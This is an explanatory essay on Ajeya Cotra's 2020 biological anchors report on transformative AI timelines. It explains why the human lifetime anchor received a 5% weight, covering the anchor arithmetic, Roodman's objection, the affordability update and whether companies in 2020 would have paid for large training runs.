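# Why the biological anchors report gave the human lifetime anchor only 5 percent

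## The forecast, its six anchors and what a weight means

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, is a draft report on when artificial intelligence might become powerful enough to transform the world economy. Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. Nobody had trained one, so she used six comparisons from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability. One anchor is the computation a human brain does while a child grows up, and another is the computation all animal brains have done since the first neurons appeared. The childhood anchor yields by far the smallest estimate, and she gave it only about 5%.

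The report consists of four documents and, with its appendices, is more than 200 pages long. It was still a draft in 2022, when the research institute Epoch AI published a visual guide to it, *Grokking Bioanchors*. The third document, which contains the anchors and their weights, is dated July 2020. Two AI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised on the project, though the conclusions are Cotra's own. When she released the report in September 2020, she described her estimates in *Draft report on AI timelines* as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share them widely, since they did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The 5% was therefore her own working judgement, and she says the weights in general depend on intuitions that may differ from person to person.

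### What the report estimates

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to fit a great many examples. Forecasters measure the computation this takes in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training takes so many FLOP that forecasters count them in powers of ten, and each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM. The largest training run of 2019 took about 1e23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and cost around $1 million. It produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

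Computation is attractive to forecast partly because it is easy to measure, unlike data and ideas. Another reason, according to Epoch AI, is that many of the algorithms behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on far bigger machines. By its figures, training computation had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012.

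Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that raises the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. In an interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that the definition is deliberately neutral about everything except impact on the world, and conceded that this makes it less concrete than one would like. To have something whose cost she could estimate, she used a proxy, a single trained model that would bring about this change if people deployed many copies of it everywhere. The question is then when some AI project could afford to train that model. Epoch AI suggests treating the answer as a soft upper bound on the date, because this is an unusually brute-force way to reach TAI and somebody may find a cheaper one.

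The forecast depends on how much computation the training run needs and when somebody will be able to pay for it. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed over time, which also brings forward the date when somebody can pay for it, so Cotra fixes the requirement at a single date. Her 2020 compute requirement is the least computation that would train a transformative model using the architectures and algorithms of 2020, if researchers had roughly two to five years to work on the problem. That is enough time to design the training tasks and adapt existing methods, but not for a decade of new ideas, whose effect she models separately as algorithmic progress. Several of her judgements about the anchors depend on what researchers could plausibly manage in those few years.

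### The six anchors

Two of the anchors are totals she takes more or less directly from biology. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does between birth and about age 32, and the evolution anchor starts from the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Neither involves any assumption about how large the model is or how it learns.

The other four use the brain only as a guide to how much processing a transformative model would do. Cotra puts the human brain at about 1e15 FLOP per second and guesses that a transformative model would need ten times that, 1e16, per subjective second, meaning the amount of experience that corresponds to one second for a human. (For a language model, a subjective second is the time it takes to get through the three or four words that a person reads in a second.) The cost of training is then a product:

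training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per example) × (number of examples)

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, by a rule Cotra derived mainly from existing models. The middle term, the effective horizon length, is how much subjective time one training example must cover before the model can learn from it. A model learning to write grammatical sentences gets useful feedback from every word. A model learning to pick up unfamiliar skills as quickly as a person does might need examples that last months, because it takes that long to see which of two ways of learning works better. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years of subjective time was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split the range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale, which gives three neural-network anchors. The genome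 anchor uses the same product with a long horizon, but assumes the model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (7.5e8), while the neural-network anchors assume roughly 3e14.

| Anchor | What it compares AI with | Median 2020 compute requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A network with brain-like processing, learning from examples of seconds to minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
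| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same network, learning from examples of hours to days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same network, learning from examples of weeks to decades | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
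| None of these | A requirement larger than the evolution anchor implies | – | 10% |

The table uses the figures from Cotra's own text, whereas Epoch AI's guide gives the short-horizon anchor 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%. For the lifetime anchor, the raw estimate for a human childhood is only 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised the median to 1e27 because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains. Her next step, called the affordability update here, removed probability from amounts of computation that companies could already have paid for in 2020, which raised the median to 1e28.

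The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution covers more than twenty once the spread around each median is included. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a rate that Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, the lifetime median would have cost about $100 billion and the short-horizon median $100 trillion, more than the whole world produced that year.

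She set the weights by starting at the top of the table's range and working down. She first estimated a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor's computation would fall short, adding that 25% would be defensible. She then put the chance that the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less computation would work at about 80%. Within that 80%, she gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 20% to the short horizon, 10% to the genome and 30% to the medium horizon, which she thought the most likely. The long horizon got the remaining 15%, and evolution got 10%, bringing the total to 90%.

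### From weights to a date

The second half of the model estimates how much computation a project can afford. According to Epoch AI, the model assumes that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a ceiling. Spending on a single training run climbs steeply to 2025 and then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The model multiplies the computation a project can buy in a given year by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. The result, called 2020-equivalent compute, is directly comparable with the 2020 requirement.

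The probability that training a transformative model is affordable by year Y is then a weighted sum over the anchors:

P(Y) = Σ wᵢ × P(Rᵢ ≤ C(Y))

Here wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, Rᵢ is the requirement under that anchor, and C(Y) is the 2020-equivalent compute within reach in year Y. C actually differs slightly between anchors because the ceiling on algorithmic progress does. The "none of these" case contributes nothing because Cotra assumes, somewhat conservatively, that TAI does not arrive this century if the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor.

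Suppose C has reached 3e34 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is at its median, so it contributes half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors are past their medians, so they contribute between half and all of their combined 35%. The long-horizon and evolution anchors have not reached their medians, so they contribute at most half of their combined 25%. From the table alone, the total is between about 32% and 63%. Narrowing that range requires the full distributions. An anchor can't contribute more than its weight, so the lifetime anchor never adds more than five percentage points.

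The report's headline result is that, with the full distributions, the probability is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and passes 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded that year to 2050 as her median for TAI itself, to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. The model estimates only when the computation becomes affordable. She thought it overstated the chances of TAI in the near term, when regulation or some other unforeseen bottleneck could intervene, and understated them for later decades, when researchers would have had time to find approaches that don't depend on scaling up 2020 methods. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

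### What a weight measures

There are two errors in reading the table as a list of ranges for training compute, with each weight as the probability that the true requirement falls in that range. Both affect what the 5% means.

The 2020 requirement is defined as the least computation that would be enough. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that an evolution-sized training run, or something smaller, would be enough. The evolution anchor still has a weight of only 10%, because the weight is the probability that a run of that size would be enough and nothing smaller would. An anchor can therefore have a low weight because it overestimates the requirement or because it underestimates it. The lifetime anchor is the smallest, so its low weight reflects doubt that so little computation would be enough.

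The distributions are also wide and overlap heavily. Cotra's weight on a hypothesis is the probability she gives to the requirement roughly following the distribution that hypothesis implies. She explains in a footnote that she means this broadly, so any training run whose size is "squarely in-distribution" for a hypothesis counts as that hypothesis working out, even if the run looks nothing like the one she sketched. But the same run can be in-distribution for several anchors. Her multiplier for the lifetime anchor has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. If the requirement turned out to be 1e29 FLOP, it would be one order of magnitude above the lifetime median and two below the short-horizon median, and there would be no fact about which anchor had been right.

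The short-horizon anchor also gave some probability to low amounts of compute, and the affordability update allows a rough estimate of how much. In that update, Cotra removed all the probability below 1e23 FLOP and part of the probability between 1e23 and 1e27, taking less at higher amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. Because the removal between 1e23 and 1e27 was only partial, more than a tenth of the short-horizon distribution must originally have been below 1e27. With a weight of 20%, that comes to more than 2 percentage points. The lifetime anchor then had its median at 1e27, so half of its 5%, or 2.5 points, was below 1e27.

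The comparison is loose, because Cotra chose the weights after the update and with its effect in mind, but it still gives a sense of scale. An anchor with a median ten thousand times higher contributed nearly as much probability to TAI needing very little compute as the lifetime anchor did, because its distribution was wide and it had four times the weight.

The 5% is not Cotra's probability that TAI needs less than 1e28 FLOP, because half of the lifetime anchor's distribution is above that figure and part of the short-horizon distribution is below it. Two forecasters could therefore agree closely on the chance that TAI needs that little compute and still give the lifetime anchor quite different weights, if one of them already accounts for that chance through the short-horizon anchor.

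### Roodman's objection to the mixture

David Roodman reviewed an early version of the report in April 2020 and objected to combining the anchors by weighted average at all. In a forum post, *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he argues that the frameworks are all in principle measuring the same thing. The standard Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability distributions point by point and rescale the result so that it sums to one. The report's averaging discards the information that the distributions ought to agree.

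The two procedures can give very different answers. Suppose for simplicity that the lifetime anchor, centered on 1e28, and the long-horizon anchor, centered on 1e38, are bell curves of the same width on a logarithmic scale and have equal weight. Averaging them gives two peaks, so the requirement is probably near one or the other. Multiplying them gives a single, narrower peak at 1e33, a value that neither anchor favors. Roodman calls this result weird, and explains it as the least unlikely estimate given everything we know.

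Commenters on the post mostly sided with Cotra. One described her method as Bayesian model averaging, an established technique for when one does not know which of several models is true. Another pointed out that the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors cannot both describe the first achievable TAI, so they need not agree. A third noted that Cotra had left the evolution figure unadjusted and treated it as a soft upper bound, not a best estimate. These replies seem right given how she defines a weight, because she is dividing her credence among competing accounts of the least computation that would suffice for TAI. Multiplying the distributions would suit several noisy readings from one instrument. The 5% would also have no role, because the lifetime anchor's influence on the result would depend on how narrow its distribution was.

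Roodman did not insist on the arithmetic. His larger request was that the report look for the least implausible way to reconcile frameworks that disagree so much. His own attempt led him to a single model with two levels of training. At the inner level, a network adjusts its parameters, as an animal learns while it matures. The outer level is the search for a good design, which happens through researchers' experiments in AI and happened through evolution in biology. Each step of the outer search requires a complete inner training run. The lifetime and evolution anchors are therefore compatible in this model, since the first covers the computation for one step of the search and the second covers the computation for all of it.

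## From a human childhood to a training-compute estimate

The lifetime anchor has three numbers that are easy to confuse: the raw lifetime figure, the median before the affordability update, and the median after it.

| Number | FLOP | Where it comes from | Cost at 1e17 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime figure | 1e24 | The brain's speed times 32 years | $10 million |
| Median before the affordability update | 1e27 | The lifetime figure plus three orders of magnitude, because machines learn less efficiently | $10 billion |
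| Median after the affordability update | 1e28 | The same distribution, minus much of its low end | $100 billion |

The 5% is a weight on the distribution in the last row. Epoch AI's visual guide shows how the rows can be confused. According to the guide, plugging in the brain figures suggests a requirement of about 1e27 FLOP, which seems far too low partly because the things people build are generally inefficient compared with nature. But the brain figures alone give 1e24, and Cotra got to 1e27 by allowing for that inefficiency. A reader of the guide could easily conclude that she had not yet allowed for it.

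### The lifetime figure

Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for that long does 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times what AlphaStar's training took. She notes that counting from conception would make no material difference, and stopping at age 18 would lower the total by less than half. Training need not take 32 years, however. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* points out that a simulation running at ten times real-time speed would get through thirty years of experience in three.

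The estimate of the brain's computing speed comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), another Open Philanthropy report. As Cotra explained to AXRP, the central estimate counts synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has roughly 1e15 of them, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them, so each would have to do more than a thousand times the work of a synapse to account for most of the total. Many people object that such an impressive organ must do more computation than this. Carlsmith looked into many places where the extra computation might be and, by Cotra's account, thought most of them not too plausible.

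Cotra puts the uncertainty in the brain's speed at a couple of orders of magnitude, and any error there changes the lifetime figure by the same factor. Most of the uncertainty in the forecast, though, comes from her adjustment for how machines compare with brains, which raises the estimate from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP and has a spread of about five orders of magnitude. Independent uncertainties on a logarithmic scale combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4. Knowing the brain's speed exactly would narrow the distribution only to 5 orders of magnitude.

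### Four reasons to expect machines to need more

Cotra was "quite skeptical" that a childhood was the right comparison. When she built the distribution, she set that doubt aside and asked how much training compute would most plausibly be required if the comparison were right.

She had already raised the brain's figure tenfold for the anchors that start from the brain's processing speed. She told AXRP that a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, which might save a factor of ten, but that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolution's, leaving a net tenfold increase. She thought a factor of ten was too small for the total computation of a childhood, and gave four reasons.

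One reason for the low weight is that machines already needed far more experience than people. The models Cotra looked at had trained on the equivalent of 100 to 10,000 human lifetimes, none of them was transformative, and she did not expect the amount to fall much as models grew. More experience does not translate directly into more computation, because the models of the time did far less computation per subjective second than a brain does. AlphaStar, for example, trained on thousands of lifetimes of play using less than 1e24 FLOP. The extra experience pushes the requirement above the lifetime figure only if the model is also within a few orders of magnitude of a brain in size.

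Size enters the calculation twice. Under the rule that Cotra uses for the neural-network anchors, a model that does more computation per subjective second also has proportionally more parameters, and a model with more parameters needs more examples. If F is the computation per subjective second, and the number of examples grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters (roughly the exponent she assumes), then

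training FLOP ∝ F × F^0.8 = F^1.8

Making the model ten times larger than the brain therefore multiplies the training computation by 10^1.8, or about 63, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude. That accounts for most of the shift to 1e27. The argument is odd for this anchor, though, because the lifetime anchor has no rule linking data to model size. Cotra uses the exponent from such a rule without its constant factor. Including that factor would bring the result closer to the short-horizon anchor's median of 1e31.

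Her next reason is a comparison between engineering and biology. Paul Christiano, one of the project's advisors, had briefly compared a range of human technologies with their natural counterparts. According to Cotra, he found that human artifacts tend to be 1 to 3 orders of magnitude worse than nature in the energy they use while running, and 3 to 5 orders of magnitude worse in what they cost to manufacture. Solar panels are an extreme case. She told AXRP that they convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but are far more expensive to make. A graphics processor, the type of chip used to train AI models, is closer to the typical pattern. By Christiano's figures, it is 1 to 2 orders of magnitude worse than a brain in computation per unit of energy, and 4 to 5 orders of magnitude worse in the energy needed to build it.

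Cotra thinks a brain's FLOP per second is more like what it takes to run an organ, and the computation of a whole childhood more like what it takes to make one, so the lifetime figure should get the larger penalty. She does not spell out how she reaches three orders of magnitude, but the reasoning she used for running an organ gives the same number. The middle of the range for manufacturing is four orders of magnitude, and subtracting one because the model can do less than a human leaves three.

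The analogy is loose, and Christiano had little confidence in his manufacturing estimates. It also describes the gap at only one moment. Cotra attributes nature's advantage to evolution having had billions of years to work on eyes, while a tiny fraction of humanity has spent about a century on cameras, which keep improving. A penalty based on the gap in 2020 is about right for a requirement defined by 2020 methods, but it isn't permanent.

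Her last reason is that babies may have a head start because they inherit from evolution a sense of what faces look like, how languages are structured, where one object ends and another begins, and how things move. Cotra assumes here that giving a model the same priors would be relatively easy, but researchers might still need trial and error to build them in, or the model might need a fixed amount of extra learning at the start to catch up. This can account for only a modest part of the shift. If supplying the priors turned out to be very hard, a childhood would be the wrong comparison, and that possibility should lower the anchor's weight instead of raising its median.

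### How firm the factor of a thousand is

Cotra does not say how much each reason contributes, and adding them up would count some things twice, since the experience that existing models needed and the effect of model size both concern data. She writes that she settled on three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily". Two or four would have been about as easy to defend. In a symmetrical bell curve with a spread of five orders of magnitude, moving the median by one order of magnitude changes the probability below any given level by at most about eight percentage points. At a weight of 5%, that changes the overall forecast by less than half a point.

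A factor of a thousand is large compared with a child, and Cotra describes the hypothesis as involving only a "relatively modest constant factor", but it is very small compared with how machines learned in 2020. A model doing 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would use up 1e27 FLOP in 1e11 subjective seconds, or 100 lifetimes. That is about as much experience as GPT-3, the largest language model of the time, got from its training text. If the model had 3e14 parameters, it would see one second of experience for every 3,000 parameters. Cotra points out that even with a horizon of less than a second, extrapolating from existing models gives a training-compute estimate orders of magnitude higher.

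The shift removes the requirement that machines match a child's efficiency, but it does not bring the lifetime anchor into line with the trends behind the neural-network anchors. For the anchor to be right, either a much smaller model would have to be enough, or a large model would have to learn from far less data than those trends predict.

### The shape of the distribution

To turn this into probabilities, Cotra multiplied her distribution for the brain's speed by a billion seconds, and then by an uncertain factor representing how machines compare with brains:

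requirement = (brain FLOP per second) × 1e9 seconds × 10^k

The exponent k has a median of about 3 and a standard deviation of about 5. It follows a skewed bell curve with the longer tail toward larger requirements, so 10^k has a skew-log-normal distribution. She based the standard deviation on her beliefs about algorithmic progress, not on anything known about childhood.

If the lifetime anchor is the right one, there is about a 50% chance that researchers could train a transformative model with at most a thousand times the computation a brain does by age 32. The requirement could also be much larger, because the probability tails off slowly above this median. One standard deviation above it is 1e32 FLOP, or a hundred million lifetimes. The evolution anchor has the same spread but a median shift of zero and a skew to the left, so the long tails of the smallest and largest anchors both extend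 into the range that the neural-network anchors cover.

If the bell curve were symmetrical, k would be negative about 27% of the time, and the right skew lowers that only a little. Before the affordability update, the lifetime anchor therefore gave roughly a one-in-four chance that a machine would need less computation than a child's brain. Cotra's four reasons don't support this, since they all suggest that machines are less efficient. She was very unsure of the size of the gap, so she used a wide curve, and that curve extends below zero.

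### Which version got the 5 percent

An earlier version of Cotra's model used about one human lifetime of computation, which gave the combined forecast two distinct peaks. She replaced it with a thousand lifetimes because one seemed much less likely. The 5% is therefore her weight on the form of the hypothesis she considered most plausible.

The literal claim that 1e24 FLOP or less would be enough gets much less than 5%. Under the bell-curve approximation, only 1% to 2% of the lifetime anchor's distribution is at or below 1e24 FLOP after the affordability update. Because the anchor has a weight of 5%, that part of the distribution adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the overall forecast.

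Cotra's median for this anchor already allows for a model needing a thousand times as much computation as a child to learn the same things, so an argument that it needs a hundred times as much is not a reason to go below 5%. A lower weight would require either a gap of more than a thousand times or a separate reason to think that training runs in this range would fail.

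## The argument that such AI would already exist

In 2020, a large company could already afford many of the training runs that the lifetime anchor covers. If runs of that size were enough for transformative AI, someone would probably have trained it already, but nobody had. Cotra considered this major evidence against the anchor, and it is the only one of her reasons for which she explicitly adjusted the probabilities.

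### The premises

Her argument has four premises:

1. If the lifetime anchor is right, there is a good chance that somebody could have trained a transformative model in 2020 for $30 million to $1 billion, or even less.
2. Many companies could have paid that much.
3. If it would have worked, at least one of them would have done it.
4. None of them had.

Together these make the anchor less likely without refuting it, because the first and third premises hold only with some probability.

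The dollar figures assume 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the rate implied by AlphaStar's training. Cotra also calculates in the report that training a model with as many parameters as the mouse genome has bytes, using one hour-long example per parameter, would take 2.7e23 FLOP and cost $2.25 million. That is 1.2e17 FLOP per dollar, nearly the same rate. At 1e17, $30 million buys 3e24 FLOP, about three times the lifetime figure, and $1 billion buys 1e26.

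The first premise is true of only part of the anchor's distribution. Before the affordability update, the median was 1e27 FLOP, which would have cost $10 billion. In a symmetrical bell curve with that median and a spread of five orders of magnitude, about 40% of the probability is at or below 1e26 FLOP, which would have cost $1 billion. About a fifth is below 1e23 FLOP, the size of a run that had already taken place, although the right skew of Cotra's curve makes that share smaller. Half of the distribution is above 1e27 FLOP, and nobody had spent anything like $10 billion on a training run, so the absence of transformative AI in 2020 is very weak evidence about whether a run of that size would work.

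### Mispriced companies and a jump in growth

Cotra also gives two broader versions of the argument. The first appeals to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information, so large bargains don't last long. If a few hundred million dollars could have bought a model that would transform the world economy, then AI companies, and the chips and researchers they depend on, were worth far more than anyone was paying for them, or "radically mispriced" in Cotra's words.

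The argument from share prices involves more people than the original argument, because anybody with savings could have bought shares in the limited number of companies able to carry out a large training run. The extra evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because investors learn what AI can do largely from those companies. If no company knew that a $300 million run would produce transformative AI, investors had no way to find out, and share prices would have been the same.

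The other version is based on continuity, since technologies and their economic effects generally develop gradually. Cotra argues that under the lifetime anchor, the value machine learning adds to the economy each year could rise in a very short time from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, several times what the whole world produced in 2020. Economic growth would go from about 3% a year to about 30% without passing through the rates in between.

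The continuity argument holds even if nobody knew that transformative AI was within reach. If $100 million were enough to transform the economy, then models costing a few million dollars should already have been doing a lot of valuable work, and companies would have discovered this without looking for it. In that case, Cotra expected AI to be adding much more economic value than it was.

This argument counts more against a requirement that is close to what people had already tried. If 1e24 FLOP were enough, training AlphaStar had already used a tenth of that, and one would expect models of its size to be close to transformative. If the requirement were 1e27 FLOP, AlphaStar had used only a ten-thousandth of it, and a model that small could easily have had little economic value. Nobody had yet trained the models in between, so nobody knew whether they would be as valuable as continuity predicts.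 Cotra grants that markets are not always efficient and that progress is not always continuous.

### The affordability update

To turn the argument into numbers, Cotra changed the probability distributions of all six anchors in the same way. She describes this as a loose approximation to a Bayesian update, which revises the probability of each possibility in proportion to how well it predicts what people have observed.

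The update removes everything below 1e23 FLOP, AlphaStar's level, and nothing above 1e27, where she assumes that the evidence has no bearing. Between the two, the share of the original probability that she keeps rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation:

share kept = (log₁₀ FLOP − 23) / 4

| 2020 compute requirement (FLOP) | Cost at 1e17 FLOP per dollar | Share of the original probability kept |
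|---|---|---|
| Below 1e23 | Under $1 million | 0% |
| 1e24 | $10 million | 25% |
| 1e25 | $100 million | 50% |
| 1e26 | $1 billion | 75% |
| 1e27 and above | $10 billion and above | 100% |

Finally, she rescales each distribution so that its probabilities again add up to one.

The last column can be read as the probability that nobody would have trained a transformative model by mid-2020 if that amount of computation had been enough. Cotra in effect gives an even chance that companies would have missed the opportunity if training had cost $100 million, and a three in four chance if it had cost $1 billion.

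The update is milder than the way Cotra sometimes describes her view. In her AXRP interview, she told Filan that a billion dollars is "something that a lot of people have lying around" and that she would have expected it to have happened at that price. The update removes only a quarter of a hypothesis's probability at the $1 billion level. She also said in the interview that she became indifferent at $30 billion, whereas the update's cutoff of 1e27 FLOP comes to $10 billion at the rate used here. The two figures agree if a dollar bought only about 3e16 FLOP in 2020. If the cutoff were three times higher, at 3e27 FLOP, the lifetime anchor would lose only about two more percentage points of its probability.

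The update removed 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each of the others. A symmetrical bell curve gives a similar figure for the lifetime anchor, about 35%. The real figure should be lower because the actual distribution is skewed, with less probability at the low end.

The anchor would have lost more probability in the update if Cotra had used the childhood comparison literally. A bell curve of the same width loses about 58% of its probability when centered on 1e24 FLOP, compared with 35% when centered on 1e27. Someone who thinks a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child therefore has a harder time explaining why such AI doesn't already exist, because the training run would have cost only about $10 million. Allowing for machines that learn a thousand times less efficiently makes the anchor easier to defend against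 this argument, but moves it further from the childhood comparison it started from.

### Why the weight changes as well as the distribution

Cotra uses the update both to change the shape of the lifetime anchor's distribution and to help justify giving the anchor a low weight. Doing both doesn't count the same evidence twice.

Imagine 1,000 possible worlds. Suppose that the lifetime anchor is right in 70 of them, the short-horizon anchor in 210, and something else in the remaining 720. In each world there is some true compute requirement, and in some of them it is so low that companies would already have trained a transformative model. The evidence eliminates those worlds. By Cotra's percentages, that means 21 of the 70 lifetime worlds and 21 of the 210 short-horizon worlds. (The small losses from the other anchors make little difference, so this example ignores them.)

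That leaves 49 lifetime worlds out of 958, or about 5%. Eliminating those 21 worlds lowers the anchor's weight, because fewer lifetime worlds remain, and changes its distribution, because the remaining ones have higher requirements on average.

The general rule is that an anchor's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the share of its distribution that the evidence leaves in place:

new wᵢ = (old wᵢ × kᵢ) / Σ (old wⱼ × kⱼ)

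Here kᵢ is the share of anchor i's distribution that is left, about 0.7 for the lifetime anchor and 0.9 for the short-horizon anchor. This is the standard rule for Bayesian model averaging.

Keeping the lifetime anchor's old weight would have been a mistake. Removing 30% of its distribution and rescaling the rest multiplies every probability above 1e27 FLOP by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. With the old weight, the absence of transformative AI in 2020 would therefore have made the anchor contribute 43% more probability to requirements such as 1e28 or 1e29 FLOP, even though Cotra assumed that this evidence has no bearing on those levels. Lowering the weight by the same factor cancels the increase. The 49 remaining worlds are the same as before, and their share of the total rises only because the total has fallen from 1,000 to 958.

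Cotra could still have counted the absence of transformative AI twice in another way, because she did not compute the weights with this formula. She considered each anchor and chose a round number, so she could have lowered the lifetime anchor's weight once when judging how plausible it seemed and again for the update. The broader arguments about mispricing and continuity make this easier to do by accident, because they rest mostly on the same observation. Nothing in the report shows that she did this, and she mentions the efficient-market argument only once when explaining the 5%.

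### How much of the low weight it explains

When she assigns the weight, Cotra says the efficient-market argument gives "almost a factor of ~2" update against the lifetime anchor. The 30% loss divides the weight by only about 1.4, and dividing it by two would require losing half the distribution.

Half of the distribution was already below 1e27 FLOP, so Cotra would have arrived at a factor of exactly two if she had ruled out everything below that level instead of removing it gradually. She doesn't explain the difference. She may have rounded generously, or allowed for the mispricing and continuity arguments in addition to the calculation. With a cutoff at 1e27, the argument could have contributed a factor of at most two, however efficient one thinks markets are.

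Working backwards from 5% gives a rough idea of what the weight would have been without the argument:

- If the factor was 1.4, the weight was about 7% before the update.
- If the factor was two, the weight was 10% before allowing for the changes in the other weights, and about 9% after.

This is a reconstruction, since Cotra never states a weight from before the update and probably never had an exact one in mind. It suggests that the argument lowered the lifetime anchor's weight by only two to four percentage points. Without the argument, the lifetime anchor would still have had a lower weight than the short-horizon, medium-horizon or long-horizon anchor.

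She told Filan that she first gave all the anchors equal weight to see what the forecast looked like. With 10% set aside for the possibility that none of them is right, each of the six would have 15%. The affordability argument accounts for at most four of the ten percentage points between that and 5%. Equal weights are an arbitrary starting point, but most of the reduction from them came from other reasons. In the interview, the first reason she gave for lowering the anchor's weight was that it would require a real break from how machine learning works.

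The update removed little of the total probability but could have had a larger effect on the near-term forecast. In the worlds example, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together lost 42 worlds out of 1,000, or about four percentage points of the whole forecast. Cotra told Filan that the model gave about a 3% chance of transformative AI within five years. She had removed the requirements that companies could have met soonest, so restoring them could have more than doubled that figure. However, part of the removed probability was below 1e23 FLOP, and anyone who restored that part would have to explain why transformative AI had not already arrived.

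This helps explain a disagreement she describes in the same interview. She said that many people who expect transformative AI within about five years feel that she overestimates how efficient markets are and has ruled out their view a priori. She replied that she sort of had, but not absolutely. The critics have a point about the five-year forecast, since the update removed much of the probability that their view depends on. The update made little difference to her median date of around 2050, which depends mostly on the neural-network anchors.

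### Could companies have paid?

Companies could clearly have afforded a training run at the lower end of the range. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending roughly $20 billion a year on research and development at the time. The fourth document of the report estimates that the leading AI companies each had about $100 billion in cash and might have been able to borrow several hundred billion more. A $1 billion training run would have used about 1% of one such company's cash.

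The same document estimates, however, that an entire project in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, because researchers run many experiments first and need salaries. A project with a $30 million final run would therefore cost $300 million to $3 billion, which a large company could still afford. With a $1 billion run, the project would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and the top of that range would have used up all of a company's cash without proof that the method would work.

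The best reply is that the ratio should shrink as runs get larger, because a company can test ideas on small models instead of repeating a billion-dollar run a hundred times. The report expects the ratio to fall to between two and ten for this reason. A $1 billion run would then be part of a $2 billion to $10 billion project, which is affordable but large enough that a board would want good evidence first. The second premise is therefore solid for requirements up to about 1e25 FLOP and weaker toward 1e27. Cotra's sloping adjustment roughly allows for this.

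### Would they have paid, if it would have worked?

People with short timelines reject the premise that if a $300 million training run could produce transformative AI, a company would already have done it. In 2020 no company knew how much computation transformative AI would take. Even if a run of that size could have worked, a company would have had to think success likely enough to justify the expense, and to choose a suitable model, training task and dataset.

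The largest known training runs had cost only a few million dollars, with outside estimates for GPT-3 at around $5 million. So nobody had tried a run costing between roughly $10 million and $10 billion, and there were no failures in that range to count against the anchor. The case against the anchor there relies on inferring from companies' incentives that they would have made the attempt if it had been going to succeed.

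Some observers argued in 2020 that the incentives were not working in this way. They believed that Google Brain and DeepMind, two of the best-funded laboratories, did not expect scaled-up versions of existing models to lead to general intelligence, and that DeepMind's leaders preferred to reproduce the brain's abilities one module at a time. OpenAI did believe in scaling, but it was a much smaller company. If those observers were right, the companies with the most money were the least likely to test scaling, and the absence of large training runs in 2020 reflects their opinions about AI more than the amount of computation such AI requires. Companies became willing to spend more once scaling had shown results, and by 2024 the head of one leading laboratory was talking about training runs that cost close to a billion dollars.

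Cotra's model of future spending also depends on what companies believe. She told Filan that its figures are what companies would spend if they thought they had a good chance of building some extraordinary AI system. That assumption is reasonable for forecasting when somebody could afford transformative AI. The efficient-market argument requires the stronger assumption that companies in 2020 already thought they had such a chance, or would have thought so if the chance had been real.

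The best defense of the premise that someone would already have tried is that they didn't have to think success very likely. Cotra estimates that transformative AI would add hundreds of trillions of dollars of value a year. A company that expected to keep $1 trillion in total would break even on average on a $1 billion run with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. For a $30 million run, the chance could be as low as three in 100,000. Only one laboratory, billionaire or government with enough money had to be convinced.

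This defense works well for small sums and less well for large ones. A company can gamble $30 million several times on something that will probably fail. Cotra herself says that a company's willingness to pay depends on how the profit would be split between it and the rest of society, and she thinks people are quite risk-averse when the sums are very large. Filan suggested that a company might also hold back because it thought building such a system carried a high risk of human extinction, but Cotra did not expect the relevant companies to be so altruistic.

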